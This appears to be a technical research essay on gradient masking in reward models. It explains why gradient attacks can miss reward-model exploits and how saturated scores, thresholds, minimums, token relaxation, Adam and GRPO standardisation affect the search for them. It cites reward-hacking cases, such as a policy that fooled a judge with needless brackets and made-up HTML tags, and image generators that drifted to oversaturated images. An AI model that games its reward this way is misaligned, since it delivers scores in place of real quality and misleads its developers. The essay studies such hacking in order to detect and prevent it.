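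Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Unless two linear functions rank everything identically or one of them is constant, some direction raises one and lowers the other. A policy set with room to move in every direction therefore contains a hackable pair. For finite sets, they found that useful unhackable rewards always exist. A corrected version of that result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A neural network that samples its outputs can change their probabilities by any small amount, so it is closer to the robot that randomises.

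Almost every learned reward is hackable by this standard, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the standard as too restrictive for that reason. It proposes that reward hacking should be defined as occurring only when the true reward falls below a set threshold. Skalse and colleagues also call their definitions conservative. The definitions make no assumption about the path optimisation takes, and they leave open whether a hackable reward might be safe under limited optimisation.

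### Four things a claim must name

A claim of resistance should therefore name four things:

- the search set, meaning the outputs that the method could return if it had a perfect guide;
- the optimiser, including its starting policy and settings;
- the budget, in training steps or in queries to the reward model;
- a measure of true quality that does not come from the reward model.

For example, a developer might report that 2,000 steps of GRPO in groups of eight, starting from a named policy and using 500 named prompts, produced no response that both scored above the top 1% of the initial responses and was judged by human raters to be worse than a typical initial response. Someone else could repeat that test and possibly refute the claim.

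The choice of quality measure is easy to neglect, but it can change whether a result looks like an exploit. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained image generators by backpropagation through the preference scorer HPSv2 and checked the results with two other scorers, PickScore and ImageReward. On one benchmark, the training method AlignProp raised the images' HPSv2.1 rating from 23.57 to 24.93. PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, which suggests an exploit, but ImageReward rose from −0.069 to 0.032, which suggests a real improvement. Kim and Sim describe the result as mild reward hacking, but a developer who checked only ImageReward would have concluded otherwise. They note that such checks work only if the scorers have different weaknesses. They also added a comparison by 17 human annotators, which they consider too small to be conclusive.

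Let S be the search set, r the reward model's score and q the independent measure of quality. An exploit is an output x in S with r(x) ≥ a and q(x) ≤ b, for stated thresholds a and b. A reward model is exploit-free on S if S contains no exploits. It resists a particular method on S if that method finds no exploits within its budget. An exploit-free model resists every method on S, but a model that resists one method can still have many exploits.

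The difference corresponds to what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. A developer sees only the worst exploit the method found, and S may contain far worse ones.

### Four explanations of a failed gradient attack

Suppose an image generator has one setting, a contrast dial x from 0 to 10, and people like the pictures only when x is between 2 and 5. An exploit is a setting outside that range that scores higher than every setting inside it. The developer attacks the reward model from x = 4 with 20 gradient steps, each moving the dial by the slope of the score. The attack ends inside the good range, which has four possible explanations.

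Suppose the reward model is r(x) = 1 − (x − 3)²/10. The attack ends at about x = 3.01, which is in the good range. The best good picture scores 1 and no picture outside the good range scores above 0.9, so the reward model has no exploit anywhere on the dial, and the attack's clean result is correct.

**An exploit exists, but the gradient doesn't lead to it.** If the same score is raised by 5 wherever x is at least 8, the attack still ends at 3.01, because the slopes below 8 have not changed. But every setting from 8 to 10 now beats every good picture, so a random setting of the dial would be an exploit one time in five. The gradient can also lead away from the exploit. An attack that starts at 9, where the score is 2.4, moves to 7.8 on the first step and then down to about 3, where the score is 1.

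**The optimiser was badly set or had too small a budget.** Let r(x) = 0.02x. The slope points towards the exploits from everywhere on the dial, but each step moves the dial by only 0.02. After 20 steps the attack has reached 4.4. It would leave the good range on step 51 and reach 10 on step 300. The developer can see the problem in the attack's record, since half of the total gain came in the last ten steps and the score was still rising when the attack stopped.

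**One method may miss an exploit that another can reach.** In the earlier example, r(x) = 1 − (x − 3)²/10, the reward model might also add 5 for a logo stamped across the picture, which people dislike. The gradient attack can change only the contrast, x. No exploit exists among the pictures it can produce, and its gradient is accurate. A policy trained by reinforcement learning that chooses both the contrast and whether to add the logo would soon learn to stamp every picture.

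Gradient masking requires that a bad input exist within the set the attack searches and that the gradient fail to help find it. Only the score with the jump at 8 meets both conditions. The plain hill has no bad input to find. On the slow climb, the gradient is correct and the attack only needs more steps. The logo lies outside the set, so the developer has to widen the set, and repairing the gradient along the dial would not help. When reinforcement learning finds an exploit that a gradient attack missed, the attack's clean record was misleading, but the cause could be masking, too small a budget or too narrow a set.

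In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for attacks on classifiers. They separate failures caused by the loss surface, such as missing or noisy gradients, from failures in running the attack, such as too few steps, a bad step size or optimising against a stand-in that omits part of the defence. They cite two published defences whose designers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries, which returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had succeeded. The attack that starts at 9 on the dial would fail in this way, since it begins on an exploit and returns a good picture.

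The boundary between masking and a small budget is not always sharp. Pintor and colleagues count an attack that gets stuck in a flat region as a failure of the attack, to be fixed by changing the loss function, although the gradients there are useless too. With a steep but continuous edge, like the sigmoid in the padded-answer example, a large enough batch would reveal the exploit. If that batch is far larger than any developer would run, calling this masking is reasonable, but the claim then depends on the budget. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an attack that passes all their checks may still miss what a stronger one would find.

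### If the developer chooses the optimiser

All of this borrows its standards from security, and a developer could object that they don't apply to training. The argument has five premises:

1. In security the attacker chooses the method, so a defence must withstand every method that the rules allow.
2. In training the developer chooses the method, and the policy changes only as that method's updates change it.
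3. The developer trains only by backpropagation through the reward model.
4. A pathwise update depends on the reward model only through its slopes at the sampled outputs.
5. None of those slopes leads towards the exploit.

It follows that training will never steer the policy to the exploit, so masked gradients protect well enough.

Athalye and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. They also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. A limit set by the training budget is different, because the developer chooses that budget and knows what it is. By the chain rule, pathwise training depends on the reward model's slopes at the sampled outputs, so two reward models with the same slopes at every sampled output give the same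 policy, even if one of them has a cliff nearby. Under the threshold definition in *Correlated Proxies*, no reward hacking has occurred if the trained policy's true reward stays high.

However, the premise that no slope leads to the exploit is doubtful. Training a policy against the reward model requires useful slopes towards good outputs, so the masking would have to hide only the slopes towards exploits. Nothing in the usual training of a reward model on human comparisons is designed to produce such selective masking.

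In the padded-answer example with a perfect step at 2, a policy that pathwise training leaves at m = 0 still produces exploits 2.3% of the time because of its own noise. The objector can fairly answer that the untrained policy did so too. But a neural reward model is usually continuous, and with the steep sigmoid about half of all batches of 64 include a sample on the edge. Averaged over many batches, the large slopes from these samples push the policy towards the exploit as strongly as score-function training does, unless the trainer caps large gradients. Without a cap, masking delays exploitation but does not prevent it. This reply rests on arithmetic, since the experiments on the underlying bias were run on simulators, not reward models.

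Developers may also use more than one method, because a scorer built for training is convenient for other purposes, such as choosing the best of several outputs after training, serving as the target of a later round of reinforcement learning, or ranking finished models. Kim and Sim, for example, used HPSv2 as the training target and a version of the same scorer as one of their three evaluation metrics. Selecting outputs with a masked scorer can cause harm. In the padded-answer example, choosing the best of eight outputs would raise the share of exploits from 2.3% to 17%. Kim and Sim did not test selection, so their work is evidence that scorers get reused but not that reuse causes harm.

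Retraining could also bring the gradient back, though for reward models this is a conjecture. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, mentions updating the reward model during training with fresh data from the current policy as one way to keep it accurate. Each update changes the weights and therefore the gradients. If the policy never produced the exploit, annotators never marked it down, so the new reward model could keep the flaw and gain a gradient that leads to it. The nearest evidence is from image classifiers, where Papernot and colleagues found that a substitute trained on the target's labels sometimes gave better gradients than the target itself.

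The objection therefore supports a narrower claim, that it is safe to train a given policy by backpropagating through this reward model for a given number of steps. This can be true of a masked model, and the developer can check it by training the policy and then judging its outputs independently. The claim no longer applies if the starting policy, the reward model's weights or the use of the scores changes.

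### Flat optima as evidence of accuracy

So far a flat reward surface has been grounds for suspicion. Ackermann and colleagues give theory and experiments for the opposite view, that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak and that a flat optimum is a sign of an accurate reward. Their method subtracts a penalty from the training objective,

maximise over φ: J(φ) − γ‖∇_φ J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its average reward under the reward model, and γ for the strength of the penalty.

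The theory has three steps. Penalising the gradient's size steers training towards regions where small changes to φ barely alter J. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a continuous output, and a reward model whose slope changes at a limited rate, such flatness also limits the slope of the score near the policy's typical output. Two similar outputs are then unlikely to receive very different scores. Finally, if the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, a big gap between similar outputs must be an error. For pairs within distance δ whose scores differ by more than K, where K exceeds Lδ, Ackermann and colleagues prove that

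excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and P is the probability that two of the policy's outputs form such a pair. With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the factor multiplying P is about 0.22. If a tenth of the pairs are sharp, the reward model's loss is at least 0.022 higher than the true reward's. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

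The inequality gives only a lower bound on the reward model's error. Sharp pairs prove that the model is inaccurate, but without them the bound is zero and the model may still be wrong. The smoothness assumption also excludes the jumps that cause masking. For the steep sigmoid, the theory's limit on the slope is above 190, but the steepest actual slope is 12.5, so the limit doesn't rule anything out.

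Ackermann and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the trained reward model's errors. They periodically reset the reference point of the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and then fell, and as it fell, so did the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss.

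They also trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Its real accuracy was 37.5% before training, 1.9% after training without any penalty and 67.8% after training with the gradient penalty. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as the policy began to hack the reward by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge.

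These results are consistent with the case against trusting flat gradients, because they concern a different gradient. Masking affects the derivative of the score with respect to the reward model's input. Ackermann and colleagues use the derivative of the average score with respect to the policy's parameters. They estimate it from samples with a variant of GRPO, so they never differentiate the reward model.

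In the padded-answer example with the bare step at 2, the input gradient is zero at every sample, but the parameter gradient grows from 0.054 to 0.40 as the policy's mean moves from 0 to 2. The sampled gradient reflects the cliff once enough outputs fall beyond it. The same penalty computed by backpropagation would be zero throughout, and the policy would look flat. A small gradient norm is better evidence if it comes from samples.

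Even then it covers only the region near the current policy. If the threshold is at 6 and the mean is 0, the optimum looks flat because no sample has come near the exploit. It also looks flat once exploitation is complete. With the threshold at 2 and the mean at 5, the gradient is 0.004 and 99.9% of outputs are exploits. The penalty can stop the policy before it reaches that point, but in this example only if γ is above about 2.1. With a weaker penalty, the policy passes the threshold and settles on the plateau beyond it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour flat but wrong optima, and that monitoring the gradient norm could then mislead. They did not observe this and know of no reward with that property.

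Kim and Sim's work is closer to the masking question because they measure flatness with respect to the scorer's input. They define sharpness as the drop in score from an image to the lowest-scoring image within a small distance ρ. They found that sharpness correlated negatively with image quality during training (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward).

However, Kim and Sim estimate the worst nearby image with one step against the scorer's gradient, so masking could distort the measure. Suppose the padded-answer reward includes its legitimate term, −0.05x², and an output sits at x = 2.05, just past the threshold. Moving x back across the threshold, within a distance of 0.1, can lower the score by 0.98. But the gradient reflects only the legitimate term, which falls as x grows, so the single step leads to x = 2.15, where the score is only 0.02 lower, and one of the sharpest points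 on the surface looks flat. This is an inference from the formula, and Kim and Sim do not discuss masking.

To fix this, they trained on the gradient at the perturbed image and policy parameters instead of the original ones. On the benchmark where AlignProp alone had scored 24.93 on HPSv2.1, the modified version scored 32.02, and PickScore and ImageReward also rose. The generator could therefore produce much higher-scoring images than it had learned to produce with the original gradients. Those images were apparently better, but a developer who had seen only the original run could not have known that the generator could produce them.

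## How a reward model's gradient becomes uninformative

Kim and Sim's generator reached higher scores when they took the scorer's gradient at a different point, although the scorer stayed the same. The gradient that reaches a policy depends on every operation between the policy's output and the final score, and several common ones weaken or destroy it. Developers add some on purpose, such as squashing a score into a fixed range or keeping only the lowest of several scores. Others come from the form of the output or from randomness in the scorer.

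A developer who suspects one of these causes can use the backward-pass replacement that Athalye and colleagues applied to classifiers. The replacement only guides the search, so an output found this way counts as an exploit only if the unaltered reward model scores it highly.

### Saturated scores

Many reward models compute an unbounded number z, called the logit, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, s = σ(z). The slope of the score is

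ds/dz = s(1 − s).

The slope of the sigmoid that turns a reward model's logit z into a score is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.000045 at z = 10 or z = −10. If each training step moved the logit by the slope at its current value, it would take about 38,000 steps to go from 10 to 11.

Software that computes the slope as s(1 − s) returns exactly zero once the computer rounds the score s to 1. This happens when z exceeds about 17.3 in single precision, and about 6.2 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks. Rounding is less of a problem for low scores, because computers represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. At z = −20 single precision still gives the correct slope of about 2 in a billion, while at z = 20 it gives zero.

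The remedy is to start the backward pass at the logit z, which leaves out the factor s(1 − s). A higher logit always means a higher score s, so the direction of improvement for a single output doesn't change.

Taking the logarithm of s restores the slope only at the lower end. The slope of log s is 1 − s, which is nearly 1 at z = −10 but still 0.000045 at z = 10. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses the lower end, in training that rewards a language model's reasoning by the probability the model then gives to the reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing, and the paper considers the log-probability as an alternative reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses the upper end, in training a model to write critiques. It weights each improvement by 1/(1 − s + η), where η is a small constant. Without η, an improvement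 from 0.9 to 0.95 counts about 12 times as much as one from 0.1 to 0.15.

Developers also saturate rewards deliberately. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the reward model's score r with σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid function and r_ref is the score of a response from the initial policy. The sigmoid's input therefore starts near zero, where its slope is steepest. After one pass through the data with PPO, the policy trained on the shaped score won 70.8% of comparisons against the initial policy on a standard length-corrected benchmark, compared with 0.1% for a policy trained on the raw score. A version shifted so that its initial slope was only about 0.0004 did worse early on and later led to reward hacking.

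This shaping protects against exploitation as long as the developer trains on the shaped score. A response 5 points above the reference already earns 0.993, so an exploit 20 points above it adds less than 0.007. But the reward model still has the exploit. If a developer backpropagated through the shaped score and training stalled, the stall would be evidence only about the sigmoid. Best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking, so it would pick the exploit with or without the sigmoid, unless rounding made the scores equal.

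### Thresholds and clipping

A pass/fail judgement has zero slope everywhere except at the threshold, as in the padded-answer example. *VLAW* (2026) uses one to train robots. A vision-language model scores a video of each attempt, and the attempt counts as a success only if the model gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. This produced far fewer false successes than asking for a plain yes or no. The threshold also removes the slope, since attempts rated 0.05 and 0.79 both fail and a small enough improvement to either doesn't change the reward.

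When a reward comes from thresholding a probability, the backward pass can ignore the threshold and use the derivative of the probability. *TOPReward* (2026) skips the threshold and uses the probability itself as the reward, specifically the probability that a model answers "True" when asked whether a robot has finished its task. This gives a nonzero gradient between the extremes, but the reward saturates near 0 and 1, where the gradient becomes very small.

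Clipping a reward model's scores makes the gradient zero outside a chosen range. Fu and colleagues tested a version that limits scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean. If the scores are normally distributed, about 32% of outputs fall outside those limits and contribute no pathwise gradient. Half of these are the lowest-scoring outputs, which have the most room to improve. An upper limit alone does less to hide exploits, because outputs below it still have a gradient that can raise their scores. The usual fix is to treat the clip's derivative as 1, even outside the range.

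A scorer that picks the most likely rating from a list also produces steps. Suppose it gives a picture a 10% chance of deserving 3 points, a 60% chance of 4 and a 30% chance of 5. If a small change to the picture shifts the chances of 4 and 5 to 50% and 40%, the most likely rating is still 4, but the average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.3. *Z-Reward* (2026) uses this average as the reward and backpropagates it into an image generator.

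When a program does the judging, for example by checking that an answer is exactly right, there is no smooth quantity to differentiate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends replacing pass/fail marks with partial credit. This may be good advice for training, but it creates a new reward with its own exploits, such as collecting the partial credit without ever finishing the task. A developer testing the original check should therefore use partial credit only to guide the search for exploits.

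Sharpening a reward makes its gradient stronger for outputs near the target and weaker for distant ones. Take a reward of e^(−k·d), where d is the squared error of an answer and k sets the sharpness. At a squared error of 2, the slope is 0.14 for k = 1 and 0.00000002 for k = 10. At a squared error of 0.1, the slopes are 0.9 and 3.7. *Q-DeepSight* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, therefore starts with a gentle reward and sharpens it during training. The developer could do the same on the backward pass of an attack.

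### The minimum over steps

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, and developers often use the lowest step score as the overall score. If the step scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the overall score is 0.3. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the third step score and 0 with respect to the other two.

The derivative is correct, but it is a poor guide when one change affects several steps. Suppose inserting an amount t of some phrase raises the third score by t and lowers the second by 2t. The best value is t = 1/6, where both scores are about 0.47. The total's slope at t = 0 is 1, because the third step alone determines the total there. With a step size of 0.3, the attack moves to t = 0.3, where the second score falls to 0.2 and brings the total below its starting value of 0.3.

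A smooth minimum spreads the gradient over all the steps. One form is

−T · log Σ e^(−r_i/T),

where r_i are the step scores and T is a temperature. Its derivative with respect to each score is that step's share of the sum. At T = 0.1 the shares are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, which hardly differs from the true minimum. At T = 1 they are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.46, so every step receives a signal. However, the direction can now be wrong, since the slope for the phrase becomes 0.46 − 2 × 0.28, or about −0.1, although adding a little of it would raise the true score. An attacker has to try several temperatures.

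Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use similar weights to train a policy with reinforcement learning. They multiply each step's score by its weight and don't differentiate the result. When they added up the step scores instead, training collapsed because the policy learned to write high-scoring remarks about the problem and never solve it. Taking the minimum greatly reduced this problem. The minimum can make a scorer harder to exploit and also make its gradient sparse, and either effect would make a gradient attack less successful. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, suggest that the minimum protected one process reward model from their gradient attack, although reinforcement learning later exploited it.

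Other ways of combining scores let one large error shrink the gradient for all the others. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026) calls this "outlier gradient masking" and studies it in a reward based on the errors on many geometric constraints. If the reward is a function φ of the overall error L = √(Σ r_i²), its slope with respect to one error r_i is |φ′(L)| · r_i/L. If φ(L) = e^(−L) and the errors are 0.1, 0.1 and 10, the slope for the first error is about 0.0000005. Adding up a separate e^(−r_i) for each constraint gives that error a slope of 0.9, and the paper proposes a reward of this additive kind. The paper's reward is a formula rather than a trained network, but a learned scorer that combines its parts through a single norm would behave the same way.

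### Text made of discrete tokens

A language reward model reads text as tokens and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each one. The score is differentiable with respect to these vectors, so backpropagation gives a gradient g at the embedding of every token. To estimate the effect of replacing token a with token b, an attacker computes

R(b) − R(a) ≈ g · (e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. This is a linear guess. It extends the slope at one point over the whole distance to another token, and that distance can be far too large for the slope to stay constant.

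Suppose the embedding is a single number, the current token sits at 0, and the score is R(e) = 0.5e² − 0.2e. The slope at 0 is −0.2. For candidate tokens at −1, 1 and 2, multiplying the slope by the distance from 0 gives predicted changes of 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, but the actual changes are 0.7, 0.3 and 1.6. An attacker who tries candidates in order of predicted change would try the token at 2 last, even though it raises the score the most.

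Attackers usually get around the discreteness of tokens by letting each position hold a mixture of them. This relaxation replaces the one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, with probabilities p_v that add up to 1. The model then receives the average embedding Σ p_v e_v. The attacker can change the probabilities smoothly, but no real text corresponds to a mixture. In the example, an even mixture of the tokens at −1 and 1 has embedding 0 and scores 0, while the tokens themselves score 0.7 and 0.3. A mixture can also score highly when every nearby token scores badly.

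An attacker can end up with real tokens by adding a penalty on the entropy of the mixture, −Σ p_v log p_v, which is zero only when one token has all the probability. Tiwari and colleagues increased the weight of this penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps.

They combined it with Gumbel-softmax, which makes the mixture resemble a random draw. Gumbel-softmax adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability. Picking the token with the highest total would sample exactly from the probabilities, but that choice isn't differentiable, so the method instead divides the totals by a temperature τ and applies a softmax. When two tokens' totals differ by 2, a temperature of 1 gives a mixture of 88% and 12% with a slope of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the mixture is almost exactly one token, but the slope is 0.00000002. Lowering the temperature to make the text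 more realistic therefore brings back saturation.

A straight-through estimate scores the real, discrete token on the forward pass and uses the derivative of the mixture on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues describe it as a special case of their backward replacement. The score is now that of real text, but the gradient still comes from a single point, and in the example it would still rank the token at 2 last. Changing the backward pass cannot fully fix this, because the useful information is the score at the other token. An attacker can use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then score each one, but this works only if the shortlist includes a good token.

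### Random scorers and ensembles

Some scorers give a different result each time, for example because they crop an image at random or pick one of several reward models for each batch. The average score over the random draws is then what matters, but the gradient of a single draw can point in the opposite direction from the gradient of the average. If two models have slopes of 3 and −1 at some output, the average slope is 1, but a developer who picks one model at random moves the output the wrong way half the time.

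As with randomised classifiers, the fix is to average the gradient over many draws. The number needed depends on how much the slopes vary. If the average slope is 0.1 and the standard deviation between draws is 1, the standard error of the average over K draws is 1/√K. With 100 draws the error is as large as the slope, and reducing it to a tenth of the slope takes 10,000 draws. If the members' slopes cancel exactly, the average score is flat at that point, and more draws will not produce a useful gradient.

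An ensemble's gradient also depends on how the ensemble combines its members. If it takes the lowest score, only one member supplies the gradient at any output, and the problems of taking a minimum recur. Fu and colleagues tested a published weight-averaging method by training five reward models and averaging their parameters into one network. This network's gradient has no sampling noise, but because the network is a sixth model, its gradient can differ from the mean of the five models' gradients.

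### Small gradients and Adam

Saturation of the sigmoid shrinks a gradient without changing its direction. By the chain rule, the gradient of s = σ(z(x)) with respect to an output x is s(1 − s) times the gradient of z, so the same number multiplies every component. The gradient at z = 10 is tiny but still points towards higher scores, and the common optimisers correct for its size.

Adam, a standard optimiser, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares for each parameter. It changes the parameter by

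η · m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, usually 10^(−8). Multiplying every gradient by 0.000045 multiplies both m and √v by 0.000045, so the factor cancels. With a steady gradient of that size, Adam takes 99.98% of its full step. The cancellation fails when the gradient is no larger than ε. A slope of 2 in a billion, as at z = −20, gives 17% of a full step. The sign function in PGD also discards the gradient's size.

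Adam's rescaling corrects for small gradients only if they all shrink by about the same factor. In a batch of two images, one with logit 10 and one with logit 0, the sigmoid's slope is about 5,500 times as large for the second image, which therefore almost entirely determines the average gradient. Adam rescales that average but can't recover the first image's contribution. Starting the backward pass at the logit also solves this problem.

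Adam also rescales noise the same way it rescales a weak signal. If the gradients are pure rounding error, with random signs and zero mean, the ratio m/√v still has a typical size of about 0.23 at the usual settings, so the policy keeps taking sizeable steps in random directions. A developer who checked only the size of the updates would see nothing unusual.

Masking is therefore mainly a matter of direction. The ImageNet classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined had large gradients that pointed the wrong way. In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) deliberately changed the direction of reward gradients. They improved images by adjusting the noise from which a one-step generator starts, and projected each reward gradient onto patterns with the statistics of ordinary random noise. The method reached a similar aesthetic score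 in 30% of the time the best earlier method needed, and they report that it prevents reward hacking. It does this partly by blocking changes that would make the noise stop looking random. A run without reward hacking would therefore be stronger evidence about the restricted search than about the reward model.

### Why reinforcement learning can pass through saturation

Reinforcement learning does not differentiate the scorer, so a flat sigmoid affects it only by making the scores nearly equal. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then removes most of that effect by standardising the scores within each group. The standardised score, called the advantage, is

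A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation).

Four outputs with scores of 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00003 and 0.00004 have a mean of 0.000025 and a standard deviation of 0.0000112, so their normalized advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same advantages, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change them.

Standardisation doesn't undo the curve of the sigmoid, however. Outputs with logits of 10, 11, 12 and 13 get advantages of −1.65, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. These preserve the order, but the update mostly discourages the worst output and hardly separates the best two. With logits of −13 to −10, the pattern reverses, and the update mostly encourages the best output.

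Whether reinforcement learning can still learn from a saturated reward model also depends on the implementation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the three algorithms differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it and Dr. GRPO does not. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for pass/fail rewards with one success in a group of eight, omitting the division makes the advantages about three times smaller. For the four tiny scores above, it makes them about 90,000 times smaller. Adam would correct for this if every group were equally saturated, but a single group with ordinary scores would dominate the batch. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the policy gradient vanishes as the variance of the reward goes to zero.

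Even with the division, very small differences can disappear, because implementations add a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.000001 leaves the four advantages at 92% of their size, but 0.0001 leaves them at only 10%. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) adds the constant to the variance, under the square root, so even 10^(−8) cuts the advantages to 11%, because its square root is 0.0001. Rounding can remove the differences entirely. In bfloat16, logits of 10, 11, 12 and 13 all give a score of exactly 1, so the standard deviation and every advantage are zero.

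When scores are almost identical, GRPO can amplify meaningless differences. If seven of eight outputs have the same score and the eighth is higher by the smallest step that the number format allows, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that one full success among seven failures would give the same advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the standardised gradient that rises as the variance of the scores falls. For a fixed amount of noise, making the spread of scores ten times narrower raises this bound a hundredfold.

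Researchers disagree about whether standardisation helps. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, credits it with keeping the gradient signal reliable even when rewards are rare. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with dense, noisy reward-model scores and made little difference with rare, exact ones. Both can be right if the benefit depends on how much of the spread within a group reflects real differences. If real differences have a standard deviation of 0.000001 and the scorer's noise has one of 0.00001, noise supplies 99% of the variance, and GRPO trains on it at full strength.

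Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification for reward hacking in image generation. The scorers HPSv2 and UnifiedReward gave nearly equal scores to similar images from the same prompt, and GRPO turned the small differences into large advantages. Scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under HPSv2 and unnaturally dark under UnifiedReward. Replacing the scores with each image's share of wins in pairwise comparisons reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues also note that shrinking the advantages would only slow the drift, since the policy would still follow unreliable increases in score. On this account, the flaws are in the scorers, and standardisation made GRPO's updates strong enough to exploit them.

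In the padded-answer example, GRPO got no information from groups with identical scores, and such groups can make up most of a real run. *What Broke & Why* reports a run on difficult mathematics problems in which 70% of training steps had exactly zero gradient, because the easier problems produced groups of only right answers and the harder ones groups of only wrong answers. The reward curve flattened as it would at a genuine ceiling, so the guide recommends logging the share of groups with zero variance. If that share is high, a GRPO run that found no exploits may have barely searched for them.

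## Image generators trained by backpropagating through the reward

The reward's gradient must pass back through the scorer and then through the dozens of steps an image generator takes to make each picture. Researchers have trained these generators against the same scorers with both backpropagation and reinforcement learning, so this field comes closest to a natural test of gradient masking in reward models.

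### How the reward's gradient reaches the weights

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, describe the two processes behind a diffusion model. One adds noise to a training picture little by little until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise x_T and repeatedly calls a network ε_θ that estimates the noise in the current picture x_t. In the deterministic sampler that Clark and colleagues used, each step computes

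x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t))/α_t,

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} · ε_θ(x_t),

where α_t and σ_t set the shares of picture and noise at step t, and x̂_0 is the network's current guess at the finished picture. The step number counts down, usually from 50, and the scorer rates the final picture x_0. The same weights θ act at every step, so the gradient of the reward r is a sum with one term per step:

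dr/dθ = Σ_t (∂r/∂x_0) · (∂x_0/∂x_{t−1}) · (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ).

The middle factor carries the gradient back through all the later steps. It is 1 for the last step and a product of 49 derivatives for the first of 50 steps.

Three methods from 2023 differ mainly in how many of these terms they keep. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReFL along with a scorer of the same name as the paper. ReFL runs the sampler without recording gradients until a randomly chosen late step, jumps from there to the guess x̂_0, scores that guess, and backpropagates through the single step. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, scores the finished picture and backpropagates through either the whole chain or only its last K steps. AlignProp, introduced in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), draws a new K between 0 and 50 for each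 update.

Memory was one reason to cut the chain short. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that backpropagating through 50 steps would take about a terabyte of graphics memory for a single image. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training only small matrices added to the frozen network (LoRA) and recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass. Full backpropagation then fit in memory, but it still worked badly.

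### Exploding gradients and truncation

The PixelDefend paper raised the concern that gradients could vanish in a long loop. In image generators, Clark and colleagues found the opposite problem, with gradients that grow as K increases. Suppose that each step multiplies the gradient by 1.1 and that the steps otherwise contribute equally. The first of 50 steps contributes about 107 times as much as the last, and the last ten steps together supply 1.4% of the total, so the early steps obscure the signal for the late ones. If the factor is 0.9, the first step contributes 0.6% as much as the last and the last ten steps supply about 65% of the total, so little signal remains for the early steps.

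Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradient from the last step alone and the gradient from the last K steps, and found the two nearly perpendicular beyond K = 30. This does not necessarily mean the last step's gradient is wrong. If it has length 1 and the earlier steps add a perpendicular vector of length 50, the angle is 88.9°, even though the sum still contains the last step's gradient in full. In an update of fixed length, the component along that gradient is then only 2% of the length.

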